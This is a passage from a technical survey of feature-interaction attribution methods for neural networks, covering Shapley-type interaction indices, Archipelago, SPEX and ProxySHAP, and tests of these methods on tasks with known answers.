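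It is less clear how much the second derivatives contribute to this lead. Raising the threshold for an interaction from 0.1 to 0.8 left the result on MobileNet between 0.37 and 0.41. Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the strength of the interactions matters little. The choice of starting pixels mattered more. Replacing the starting pixels chosen by integrated gradients with random ones lowered the score on DenseNet from 0.38 to 0.30 for ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.52 for the birds. A version that grows groups of the same size from the same starting pixels without the Hessian would show how much the second derivatives contribute, but the main experiments do not include one.

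## Scoring interactions by comparing subsets of features, 2019 to 2026

Integrated Hessians and related methods need a model's derivatives, but the four-term difference $I$ needs only four outputs, so it works for any model that returns a score. Extending the comparison to $n$ features involves $2^n$ outputs, one for each subset of features that keep their actual values. Researchers have proposed several ways to condense these outputs into a short explanation.

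### One term for every subset

As in the Shapley value, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Harsanyi dividend of a set $S$ is

$$a(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The Harsanyi dividend of a set $S$ is the part of $v(S)$ that no smaller subset accounts for. The economist John Harsanyi used it in 1958 to study bargaining, and mathematicians call the same formula the Möbius transform. The dividend of the empty set is the baseline output, the dividend of one feature is its separate effect, and the dividend of a pair is the four-term difference $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$.

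The dividends of a set and all its subsets add up to the output for that set:

$$v(S) = \sum_{R\subseteq S} a(R).$$

No other numbers satisfy all these equations, because the output for the empty set determines $a(\varnothing)$, the output for each single feature then determines that feature's dividend, and so on up to the full set.

For $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)$ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the dividends are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the same cross-terms that CD separates. CD works inside the network, whereas dividends are calculated from its outputs alone, so they also include interactions that arise in a tanh or a ReLU.

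The product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline is 0 unless all three features are present, so its only nonzero dividend is that of the triple, which is 1.

### Three interaction indices

A full list of dividends is as long as the list of outputs. Interaction indices usually stop at small sets, such as pairs, so they need a rule for dealing with the dividends of larger sets. They build on the discrete derivative,

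$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T\cup L),$$

which measures the interaction of the features in $S$ when those in $T$ are also present. If $T$ is empty, this is the dividend of $S$.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the discrete derivative over all possible sets $T$:

$$\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

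In the triple product, the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0 when $x_3$ is absent and 1 when it is present. The index averages these two values, so each pair gets a score of ½.

The Shapley-Taylor index, from 2019, has a maximum set size $\ell$. Sets smaller than $\ell$ receive their own dividends. A set of size $\ell$ also receives an equal share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it, which gives

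$$\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} \frac{|S|\,|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

With $\ell = 2$, the triple's dividend of 1 goes to its three pairs, so each pair scores ⅓ and each feature scores 0.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as a regression. They choose scores $E_T$ for all sets of up to $\ell$ features so that the scores inside any set $S$ add up as closely as possible to $v(S)$:

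$$\min_E \sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le \ell} E_T\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. With $\ell = 1$, the solution is the ordinary Shapley value. With $\ell = 2$, each pair of features in the triple product gets ½ and each single feature gets −⅙.

Faith-Shap's negative scores improve the fit, even though no feature ever lowers this product. When exactly two features are present, the true output is 0. Faith-Shap predicts ½ − ⅙ − ⅙ = ⅙, while Shapley-Taylor predicts ⅓. Over the six subsets with one or two features, Faith-Shap's total squared error is ⅙, half that of Shapley-Taylor.

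The Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all add up when models are added, treat interchangeable features alike, and give zero to any set that contains a feature the model ignores. For single features, these axioms and completeness allow only the Shapley value. For larger sets they allow many indices, so each index needs a further axiom to single it out. The Shapley interaction index drops completeness and requires a pair's score to equal one feature's score with the other present minus its score with the other absent. Shapley-Taylor satisfies completeness and forbids passing a larger set's dividend down to sets smaller than $\ell$. Faith-Shap satisfies completeness and requires the scores to come from a weighted regression.

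Tsai and colleagues argue for their index, Faith-Shap, with the example of eleven people working on a task. One person alone earns nothing. A team of two or more earns one unit per member, minus 0.1 for friction between each pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the rule's values of 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, and the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

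The example suits Faith-Shap because most of the possible teams are large. Two people joining an empty team have an interaction of +1.9, since neither can earn anything alone. If one other person is already there, the interaction is −1.1, and in larger teams it is −0.1. No single number for a pair can describe all three situations. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction over the ten possible numbers of other people, and here the average happens to be zero.

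### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, use separate measures for finding interactions and for scoring them. The first step of their method, Archipelago, is ArchDetect, which measures the strength of the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \frac12\left[\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})}{h_ih_j}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)}{h_ih_j}\right)^2\right],$$

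where $h_i$ is the distance between feature $i$ and its baseline. The first term has all other features present, and the second has them all absent. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs. If $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$ and $x_2$ with $x_3$, the three features form one group. Testing every pair among 100 features takes about 10,000 runs of the model, because many pairs share the same runs.

The second step, ArchAttribute, scores each group $G$ by its effect on the baseline output, $v(G) - v(\varnothing)$. This equals the sum of the dividends of all nonempty subsets of $G$. Tsang and colleagues introduce an axiom called Set Attribution, which says that if a model is a sum of parts that share no features, each group's score should equal its part. In $x_1x_2 + x_3$, for example, the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ should receive all of $x_1x_2$. ArchAttribute satisfies the axiom when every part is zero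 at the baseline.

For the triple product, ArchDetect gives each pair a strength of ½(1 + 0) = ½. Archipelago merges the pairs into the triple, and ArchAttribute gives the triple a score of 1. Each pair by itself would score 0.

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | ⅓ | none |
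| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −⅙ | ½ | none |
| ArchAttribute | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The dividends are the right choice for finding which features a model needs together, because they can show that no pair is enough. The Shapley interaction index measures how strongly two features interact on average across contexts, but its scores for sets of different sizes overlap and should not be added together. Shapley-Taylor gives pair scores that add up to the prediction without changing the separate effects. Faith-Shap is better for predicting the model's output when other features are missing. ArchAttribute gives the total effect of a group of features by itself.

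A group's total effect can have the opposite sign to its interaction. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", Shapley-Taylor gives "bad" and "awful" a positive score, as Integrated Hessians did, because the second negative word adds little to the first. ArchAttribute gives the pair a negative score because together they make the review negative. The positive score correctly describes the interaction, though Tsang and colleagues consider it uninterpretable.

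This difference also affects their tests. They compared the highest and lowest 10% of each method's phrase scores for BERT's sentiment predictions with human labels. The correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.794 for SOC, 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. The labels describe the sentiment of a phrase, not the interactions within it, so the last two methods, which score interactions, had little chance of doing well. ArchAttribute amounts to running the model on the phrase alone with blanks around it, which is close to the direct feeding that Jin and colleagues tested.

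Merging puts all the words in one group if every pair interacts slightly. Tsang and colleagues therefore keep only the three strongest pairs for their text examples and the five strongest for images. The scores may then no longer add up to the prediction, and the choice of threshold determines which groups the reader sees.

### Too many subsets

Computing an index exactly requires running the model on every subset of features, which takes about a million runs for 20 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Sampling methods instead estimate the scores from a limited number of subsets. The estimator SHAP-IQ reuses each output for every interaction it estimates, but its errors grow quickly with the number of features in the interaction. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) show in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that, for interactions of $k \ge 2$ features in a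 model with $n$ features, the variance of this type of estimator has a bound proportional to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of samples. With 100 features, moving from pairs to triples makes the bound 100 times larger.

Regression is more accurate but has to estimate a coefficient for every possible interaction, and 100 features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) consider fewer pairs in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. They first select the most important words and image patches with a gradient-based method, then sample the Shapley interaction index only for pairs of a selected word and a selected patch. Masking the top-ranked pairs harmed performance more than masking random pairs. However, the method can miss interactions between features that the first step ranks low.

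Larger inputs become manageable if only a few interactions matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that most interactions were close to zero in the language models it tested. An algorithm called the sparse Möbius transform can use this sparsity to find $K$ large dividends in time proportional to $nK\log n$, but it is sensitive to noise. Computing the dividend of a set of ten features involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in the outputs become 32 times larger in the dividend.

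The number of large interactions also depends on how one describes the function. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of three features is present. Its dividends are 1 for each feature, −1 for each pair and 1 for the triple, so this simple rule takes seven terms. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a method that also allows "or" interactions, which take effect when any of their features is present. The method splits each output into an "and" part and an "or" part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions. This can give a shorter explanation, but unlike the dividends, the result isn't unique, because it depends on the rule for choosing the split.

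### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended interaction scores to inputs with about 1,000 features, when existing benchmarks stopped at about 20. They replace the dividends with Fourier coefficients,

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, v(S).$$

The coefficient for a nonempty set $T$ is half the difference between the average output when an even number of the features in $T$ are present and the average when an odd number are. Because each coefficient averages over all the outputs, small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. Simple formulas convert the coefficients into dividends and all the usual indices.

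SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every set. It chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and it can measure the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's set, SPEX repeats the measurement after switching a fixed selection of features between present and masked. The coefficient changes sign if the selection contains an odd number of the set's features. The pattern of sign changes across several selections identifies the set, and an error-correcting code from telecommunications allows for some wrong signs. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found, which can leave a single large coefficient in other groups, and repeats the search. It uses three independent groupings throughout.

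Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks of each input. On long inputs, SPEX performed up to 20% better than methods that score single features. On short inputs, where the established interaction indices were still feasible to compute, it performed about as well as the best of them.

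Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study why GPT-4o mini failed an altered version of the trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, which contains the same combination of words.

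On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sentences, SPEX's top interactions matched the sentences people had marked as necessary better than the top interactions from third-order indices did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this evidence because the human labels are a flat list that doesn't show how the sentences combine. The scoring rule has a similar weakness. It measures the share of an interaction's sentences that are on the list, so an interaction with only two of three necessary sentences gets full marks.

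### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold by training a faster model, made of gradient-boosted trees, to imitate the language model on masked versions of one input. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

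Trees suit the task if sets of features with large interaction coefficients usually contain smaller sets that also have large coefficients. In a test on 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, one feature at a time was removed from each of the sets with the largest coefficients. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

This pattern is partly a property of Fourier coefficients. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ has no separate effects or pairwise interactions, yet all eight of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, ⅛, so it is perfectly hierarchical by this measure. The pattern justifies using trees, but it does not show that language models build large interactions out of smaller ones.

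On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model. Removing the features it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the linear model selected. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP. This speedup was smaller than the reduction in model runs because fitting the trees also takes time.

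The method also works on parts of a model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features and switched off different subsets. On history questions, Llama kept more of its accuracy when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove than when they used the linear model. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in later layers.

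A score from ProxySPEX describes the trees, which may differ from the model. Thies and colleagues address this with ProxySHAP, which adds a correction:

$$\phi_S(v) = \phi_S(\hat v) + \phi_S(v - \hat v).$$

Here $\hat v$ is the tree model and $\phi_S$ is any index whose value for a sum of models equals the sum of its values for each model. ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second by sampling. It avoids Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees.

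Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX when there were few samples, and lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, when there were many. The correction did not always help, because the sampling error it adds can exceed the error it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. On CLIP, it made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

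Many of the models in the tabular tests were boosted trees, which gives a tree-based method such as ProxySHAP an advantage, but ProxySHAP also did best on transformers and other kinds of network. Except on CLIP, where the true scores were unknown, these tests measure how closely an estimate matches the exact index. They do not show whether the index explains the model well.

### Masked inputs and the baseline

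All these methods rely on the model's response to inputs with missing features, and such inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. Random masks are an extreme case, since a random mask of a 400-word review removes about 200 words and almost never fewer than 160. A method can predict the model's outputs on SPEX's test masks well without describing how the model processes an intact review. Tests that remove only the most important features stay closer to real text, so ProxySPEX's lead in those tests is better evidence that it describes how the model processes real text.

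Archipelago avoids most mixtures of real and missing features. Tsang and colleagues assume that actual and baseline values do not jointly create interactions of more than three features, because a blank has no meaning to combine with a word like "horrible". That is reasonable for a human reader, but a network may respond to blanks in unexpected ways. Jin and colleagues showed with a specially trained LSTM that a model can classify whole reviews correctly and still respond completely differently to fragments.

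The baseline also affects how many interactions there are to find. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 2, 2), a zero baseline gives a single nonzero dividend of 8. A baseline of (1, 1, 1) gives eight dividends of 1, one for every subset, so the same model at the same input can look sparse or dense. SPEX uses a mask token as the baseline, Archipelago uses an underscore or a black image, and Kim and colleagues use a vector of zeros. Their results are therefore not directly comparable, even when they use the same index.

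### How much context an interaction needs

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, ask how the interaction between two features depends on the number of other features present. They call this number the order $m$, although "order" usually means the number of interacting features. For each $m$ they compute

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|T|=m}\big[\Delta_{ij}v(T)\big],$$

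the average interaction over all contexts of that size. Averaging over $m$ gives the Shapley interaction index. For the triple product, $I^{(0)} = 0$ and $I^{(1)} = 1$, which again averages to ½.

They found the same U-shaped pattern in image, text and point-cloud networks. Interactions were strong when very few or nearly all of the other features were present, and weak in between. They attribute this to training. For each pair of features, there are $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts of size $m$. This number is one when none or all of the other features are present, and largest when about half are. In their analysis, the many different mid-sized contexts pull the network's weights in different directions, so it learns interactions in those contexts less well.

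Part of the dip could come from averaging. If a pair of features interacts positively in some contexts and negatively in others, the two effects cancel, and the middle orders have far more contexts to average over. $I^{(m)}$ can therefore be low even when the network has interactions at that order. The results also depend on the use of average values as the baseline for missing features.

Deng and colleagues then added terms to the training loss to encourage or suppress interactions of chosen orders. Networks that relied on low-order interactions generalised better and were more robust to adversarial changes, while those that relied on high-order interactions fitted the training data better and captured more of the structure of objects.

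ArchDetect measures interactions with all the other features present or all absent, the two cases in which Deng and colleagues found strong interactions. The random masks of SPEX and ProxySPEX mostly keep about half the features, the case in which average interactions were weakest. The choice of method can therefore change how the same pairs are ranked, even without estimation error.

### Explanations with guarantees

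Some explanations avoid a fixed baseline by considering every possible value of the missing features. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, however the other features change within a given range. The whole input is always sufficient, so the challenge is to find the smallest such set.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study how interactions affect the difficulty of this search. Their models are sums of small neural networks that each use only some of the features:

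$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T\in\mathcal{H}} f_T(x_T).$$

If every small network uses a single feature, an earlier algorithm finds the smallest explanation with a number of verification queries proportional to the problem's size. For each query, a program must prove whether the prediction can change, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that interactions can make the search much harder. For some constant $k$, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard even if no small network uses more than $k$ features, which is as hard as for neural networks in general. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every response. Here the choice is a set of features, and the response is any change to the others. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial number of verification queries in the worst case.

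They regain efficiency under either of two conditions. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, called strong sufficiency, which allows a missing feature to take different values in different parts of the sum. Suppose the missing feature $x_2$ appears in two parts, which contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, so the prediction stays positive and the other features are sufficient. Under strong sufficiency, both parts can contribute −2 at once, which makes the total −4, so the same features are not strongly sufficient. This definition lets an algorithm check each part separately. The set of features it finds is always sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

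The other condition is that the interactions form small, separate groups. The algorithm merges all parts that share features, much as Archipelago merges overlapping pairs. If every merged group is small, the algorithm finds the smallest explanation under the ordinary definition. In both cases, "efficient" means that the number of calls to verification and optimisation programs grows linearly with the size of the model, though each call can still take exponential time.

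Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, using models with pairwise interactions, and compared them with greedy searches that remove one feature at a time. With small separate groups, their explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets. On HELOC, a credit dataset, their explanations contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for two greedy searches, and took 12 minutes instead of about 50. Under strong sufficiency, their explanations were the smallest on only four datasets.

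The hardness result applies to explanations with guarantees, not to calculating interaction indices. The efficient algorithms also require a model that is already a sum of known parts. A transformer does not have this form, and if its interactions link all the features into one group, merging does not reduce the computation.

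## Tests on tasks with a known answer, 2019 to 2026

Many of the tests described so far compared scores with something outside the network, such as people's labels for phrases or the coefficients of a linear model. Such agreement cannot show that an explanation is faithful to the network. A lookup table of positive and negative words would match the labels quite well without running the network. And if a network has wrongly learned to treat an actor's name as a sign of a good review, a faithful method will give the name a high score, which will count as an error because people label the name neutral.

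Arras and colleagues made a similar objection to the 2018 tests of CD, because neither the linear model nor the phrase labels account for the rest of the sentence. Tsang and colleagues defended agreement with people as a goal in its own right, because users who find an explanation strange may conclude that a working model has failed. That goal is sensible when explanations are shown to users, but a test of agreement also gives high scores to explanations that hide a model's real mistakes.

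Deletion tests measure the network, but on damaged inputs of a kind that may never have appeared in its training data. When researchers design the task themselves, they know which inputs matter and how, so they can check the scores directly. This check can mislead, because the network may have learned a different way to get the right answers.

### Adding and subtracting numbers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to find two numbers in a sequence and either add them or subtract the second from the first. Each step of the sequence is a pair of values, one of which is zero. The two relevant numbers appear in one slot and the distractors in the other. The LSTMs had a single memory cell and learned the task almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. A number's score should therefore rise in step with the number, or fall if the network subtracts it, and the distractors should score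 zero.

The table gives the correlations between the two numbers and their scores, averaged over 50 LSTMs for each task. The last column gives the share of all credit that went to the two numbers in the subtraction task.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.69 | 25% |
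| Signal takes all | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
| Equal shares | 0.29 and 0.51 | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |
| Proportional | 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |
| CD | 1.00 and 1.00 | −0.26 and −0.50 | 49% |

CD was nearly perfect on addition but failed on subtraction, and its results varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the first number. An LSTM can add numbers without regard to order, but to subtract it has to remember whether a number has already appeared. Arras and colleagues expect it to use its gates for this. They suspect that CD fails because the gates are saturated (almost fully open or closed), where linearisation is inaccurate.

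A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a gate with no bias receives 10 from one of the two numbers and −5 from a distractor. The gate's value is 0.993, and it would be almost exactly 1 without the distractor, so the distractor hardly matters. But the linearisation averages the distractor's effect over both orders of adding the inputs. When the distractor comes first, it lowers the gate from 0.5 to 0.007, so its average contribution is −0.25.

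Part of the failure might come from CD's rules for cross-terms. If the first number sets a gate that gives the second its minus sign, the sign is a joint effect, and CD by design leaves joint effects out of its scores for individual inputs. This cannot explain why half the credit went to distractors, which a network this accurate must ignore. Arras and colleagues did not score the two numbers as a pair, so the test does not cover CD's interaction score.

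Occlusion probably failed for another reason. The LSTMs had always seen two numbers in training, and occlusion showed them sequences with only one.

Arras and colleagues regard the test as necessary but not sufficient. In their book chapter, they add that even signal-takes-all did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because the network then stored some of the numbers in its gates. A method that fails the test can still be useful. For example, in the deletion test on film reviews, CD came close behind signal-takes-all at finding the words that supported a correct prediction.

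### LSTMs with weights set by hand

A trained network may solve even a simple task in an unexpected way, so Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, chose every weight by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contains an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, or one of three similar pairs. Hao built two LSTMs that classify every string correctly. The first keeps seven counters in its cell, for the letters seen and the pairs completed. The second imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine whose only memory is its current state, and its forget gate erases the cell at every step.

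Hao tested five single-feature methods by repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better. The best possible result was 42.7%, and random removal gave 96.1%.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
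| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient alone | 97.8 | 96.0 |

Integrated gradients were close to optimal on one network and close to random on the other, although the two networks give the same answers. In theory, gradient methods give identical scores for networks that compute identical functions. But these two networks agree only on real strings, and integrated gradients also use points between the baseline and the string, which don't correspond to any letters. Hao also found large changes in the scores from integrated gradients between nearly identical networks, where the size of the counter's step differed by less than 0.001.

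Saturation also caused problems for relevance propagation. Another LSTM counted up for each "a" and down for each "b", so its counter returned to zero whenever it had read equal numbers of each. Relevance propagation divides credit in proportion to values, so a cell that holds zero passes none back. Hao varied how fully open the gates were. With the least saturated gates, the network was 90.1% accurate, and 0.2% of the stretches with equal numbers of each letter received no credit. With the most saturated gates, it was 100% accurate, and 99.8% of those stretches received no credit.

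The gates in these networks are far more saturated than training would usually make them. Knowing the algorithm also does not settle what the scores should be. In the string "aacb", Hao expected both copies of "a" and the "b" to receive credit. Occlusion gives neither "a" any credit in the counting network, which is correct as a measure of removing one letter, because the other "a" still completes the pair. If the output is 1 when a pair is present and 0 otherwise, the Harsanyi dividends are 1 for each "a" together with the "b" and −1 for all three letters, which one score per letter cannot express. Hao tested no interaction methods, but suggested trying CD on the same networks.

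### Interactions planted in a formula

Tsang and colleagues tested interaction detection on formulas instead of trained networks, so the interacting pairs were known. Each formula has 40 features, all set to 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. The first formula is a sum of products of feature pairs. The other three use conditions, which equal 1 if every feature in a list has a specified value and −1 otherwise. In the second formula, one condition requires features 1 to 20 to have their input values, and another requires the same of features 11 to 30. The third formula changes the first condition to require baseline values. In the fourth, the first condition requires features 1 and 2 to have their input values and feature 3 to have its baseline value.

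The table gives the probability that a method ranks an interacting pair above a non-interacting one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Integrated Hessians does not apply to the conditions because they have no useful derivatives.

| Method | Products | Actual values | Baseline values | Mixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | – | – | – |
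| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Detection from network weights | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Nearly every method was perfect on products. The large differences come from the three formulas with conditions, which Tsang and colleagues designed to suit the two settings that ArchDetect examines, one with all other features present and one with all of them absent.

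The Shapley interaction index should also have solved the second formula. Its exact values are 2/19 for a pair that appears in only one condition, 4/19 for a pair that appears in both, and zero for every other pair, so they rank the pairs perfectly. But computing them exactly takes about a trillion outputs, so the score of 0.50 presumably reflects an estimate from too few outputs. ArchDetect's advantage here is that it finds these pairs with very few runs.

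A slightly different formula would have exposed ArchDetect's own weakness. Suppose a condition requires features 1 and 2 to have their actual values and features 3 and 4 to have their baseline values. ArchDetect finds the pair of 1 and 2 when everything else is absent, and the pair of 3 and 4 when everything else is present. It misses the other four pairs because neither setting satisfies the rest of the condition, so it would report two separate groups instead of one. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions like this do not occur. As support, they report that when they added random settings to the original two on BERT and an image network, the list of top pairs soon stopped changing. But Deng and colleagues found that average interactions are weakest when about half the features are present, so random settings might add little whether or not the assumption holds.

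### Networks trained on formal languages

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used networks trained on tasks with strict rules. They trained small LSTMs, with 20 hidden units, to 100% accuracy at telling valid strings of symbols from strings with one symbol changed. Transformers gave similar results. In the first language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so only that pair should interact. In the second, a string is valid if its round and square brackets nest properly, so each bracket should interact most with its partner.

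Their measure is the average relative rank. For each pair $(i,j)$ in the set $\mathcal{I}$ of pairs that the rule links, they rank the interactions of $i$ with all other symbols, from 0 for the weakest upwards, and compute

$$\mathrm{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}} \frac{R_i(j)}{N-1},$$

where $R_i(j)$ is the rank of $j$ and $N$ is the length of the string. A perfect method scores 1, and random numbers score about 0.5.

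The tests combined each method with several baselines. Zero vectors are the usual baseline. For the first language, the tests also used averages over valid strings or over corrupted ones. For brackets, one baseline replaces each round bracket with a square one and vice versa, and another samples replacements from valid strings that contain the remaining symbols. Group ablation, the simplest method, replaces two symbols and records the change in output.

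| Method | First two equal: zero | Valid strings | Corrupted strings | Brackets: zero | Swapped type | Sampled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
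| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

The baseline mattered at least as much as the method. With zero vectors as the baseline, no method recovered either rule reliably. With a suitable baseline, every method recovered the first rule perfectly, and three of the five recovered the bracket rule. The two Shapley-type indices were the least sensitive to the choice of baseline, as long as the replacements were real symbols. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on the first language and 0.41 on brackets.

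Archipelago's jump from 0.24 to 1.00 follows from its scoring rule, which measures how far a group moves the output from the baseline. A valid baseline string already starts with two equal symbols. Replacing them with the input's two equal symbols leaves the string valid, so the correct pair scores about zero. The same replacement makes a corrupted baseline valid, so the output changes. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail, but their results for the first language contradict this.

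They also argue that a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the rule, but the bracket task has a shortcut. Changing one bracket always leaves some type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could reach 100% just by counting. The group ablation result suggests that this LSTM did more. In "(())", swapping the types of the first and third brackets gives "[(])", where the counts still balance but the nesting is wrong. A network that only counted would accept this string, and group ablation could not then have picked out the true partner every time. (As printed, the formula for group ablation would rank the true partner last, since swapping both members of a pair leaves the string valid. The published score presumably uses the opposite sign.)

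Ordinary data often allow several solutions too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study features so strongly correlated that a model can use either. The model may rely mainly on the first feature after one training run and on the second after the next. They prove that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the trained model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. A score that disagrees with the expected answer may therefore correctly describe one particular network, which is a good reason to test methods on many trained networks, as Arras and colleagues did.

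Jumelet and Zuidema then tested the methods on natural language, using the transformer RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in the sentence's grammar tree. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.75 with zero vectors as the baseline and 0.67 with padding tokens, while group ablation scored 0.70 and 0.76. Integrated Hessians reached 0.58 at best. Zero vectors were among the best baselines here, though they had been the worst for brackets. With baselines sampled from word frequencies, group ablation fell to about 0.5.

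No answer is known here, because RoBERTa may not rely on the grammatical tree, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with its judgement of a sentence. Jumelet and Zuidema say it is still an open problem whether success on a small artificial task carries over to a large model. They left out CD on the grounds that it allows interactions only between neighbouring groups. That is true of the hierarchies built with ACD, but CD itself can score any set of words.

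The older rankings of interaction methods contradict one another. Janizek and colleagues found that Integrated Hessians did better than ArchDetect on simulated data, while Tsang and colleagues found that no other method did better than ArchDetect on their formulas. In the bracket test, both methods performed worse than the Shapley-type indices. The tests of SPEX and ProxySHAP from 2025 and 2026 do not resolve the disagreement because they did not check whether a method recovers the rule that a network follows.

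### CD's error as a measure of dependence

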